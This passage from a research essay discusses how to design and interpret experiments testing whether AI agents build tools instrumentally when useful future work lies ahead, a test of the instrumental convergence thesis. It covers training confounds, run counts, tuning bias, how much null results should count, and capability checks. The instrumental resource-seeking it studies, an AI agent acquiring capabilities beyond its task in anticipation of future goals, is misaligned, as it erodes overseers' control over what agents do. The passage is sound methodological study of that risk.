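To check whether training explains tool-building, experimenters could run the combined experiment on copies of one model saved at different points in training. If the model builds more tools overall as it trains on separate coding problems, but its response to the prospect of useful future work doesn't change, training has probably taught it a habit. Experimenters could also train two copies on the same problems but let only one keep its tools between problems. If only that copy learns to build tools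 for unspecified tasks, its training rewarded preparation, so the result is weaker evidence of what agents would do without such a reward.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Small samples can easily miss real effects. To tell a building rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of runs each version needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 runs per version. Twelve versions would need about 5,200 runs, or roughly 22 for each goal in each version.

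Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had 210 runs per version, which gives an experiment only about a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Their runs included repetitions of the same model on the same task, which tend to resemble each other, so the 210 runs contain less information than 210 unrelated runs would.

Measuring D from the earlier horizon experiment takes more runs because D compares four rates. If agents build in 10% of runs when useful work follows and in 5% of runs in the other three versions, detecting the difference takes about 730 runs per version. About 40 runs per version would be enough to detect a larger effect, such as the 35-point D in the earlier example.

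Experimenters who see too little tool-building may adjust the tasks to get more, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn against doing this in only one version of the experiment. Suppose a researcher rewrites the version that announces twenty unspecified tasks until agents happen to build often, then removes the announcement and sees the rate fall. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researcher stopped rewriting at an unusually high result. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing every adjustment on randomly chosen versions and models.

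### Null results and more capable models

If the full experiment finds that agents build no more readers when useful work lies ahead, one view is that this counts against the thesis generally. Current models can plan and carry out long projects, so a tendency that most intelligent agents share should have begun to appear. Järviniemi and colleagues divided their models into four groups by capability and found no clear trend, from the weakest group to the strongest, in how strongly strategic features such as threats and conflicting goals affected behaviour. In the vault game, the larger models often built the machine less.

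The opposing view is that the thesis concerns later systems, like the superintelligent agents Bostrom had in mind. The commenter who disagreed with Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued in 2025 that models did not yet reason instrumentally enough to perform well on long tasks, and that more reinforcement learning on such tasks would strengthen this reasoning. The evidence against a trend is also dated, because newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were in the strongest group that Järviniemi and colleagues tested.

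How much a null result should count against the thesis depends on how likely that result would be if the thesis were true. In another invented example, belief in the thesis starts at 50%, and a model has a 95% chance of building no extra readers if the thesis is false. If the model may be too weak to see the benefit of a reader, it might still have a 70% chance of building none if the thesis is true, so a null result lowers the belief only to 42%. If the model clearly understands the benefit, that 70% might fall to 20%, and a null result lowers the belief to 17%. A positive result would be informative in both cases, raising the belief to 86% for the weak model and 94% for the strong one.

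Before the main runs, the experimenter can find out which case applies. A model understands the benefit if it can build a working reader on request, calculate which plan uses fewer tokens, and wait for the right moment in an abstract version of the choice, such as the one with coloured balls. A null result from a model that passes all three checks is evidence against the thesis as a claim about trained models, though a different kind of training might produce different results.

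Repeating the experiment on each new generation of models would help settle the disagreement. If D stays near zero in weak models and grows in stronger ones, that would support the second view. If D stays near zero across successive generations that pass the checks, the second view becomes harder to defend, especially if its supporters said in advance how capable a model must be for the effect to appear.
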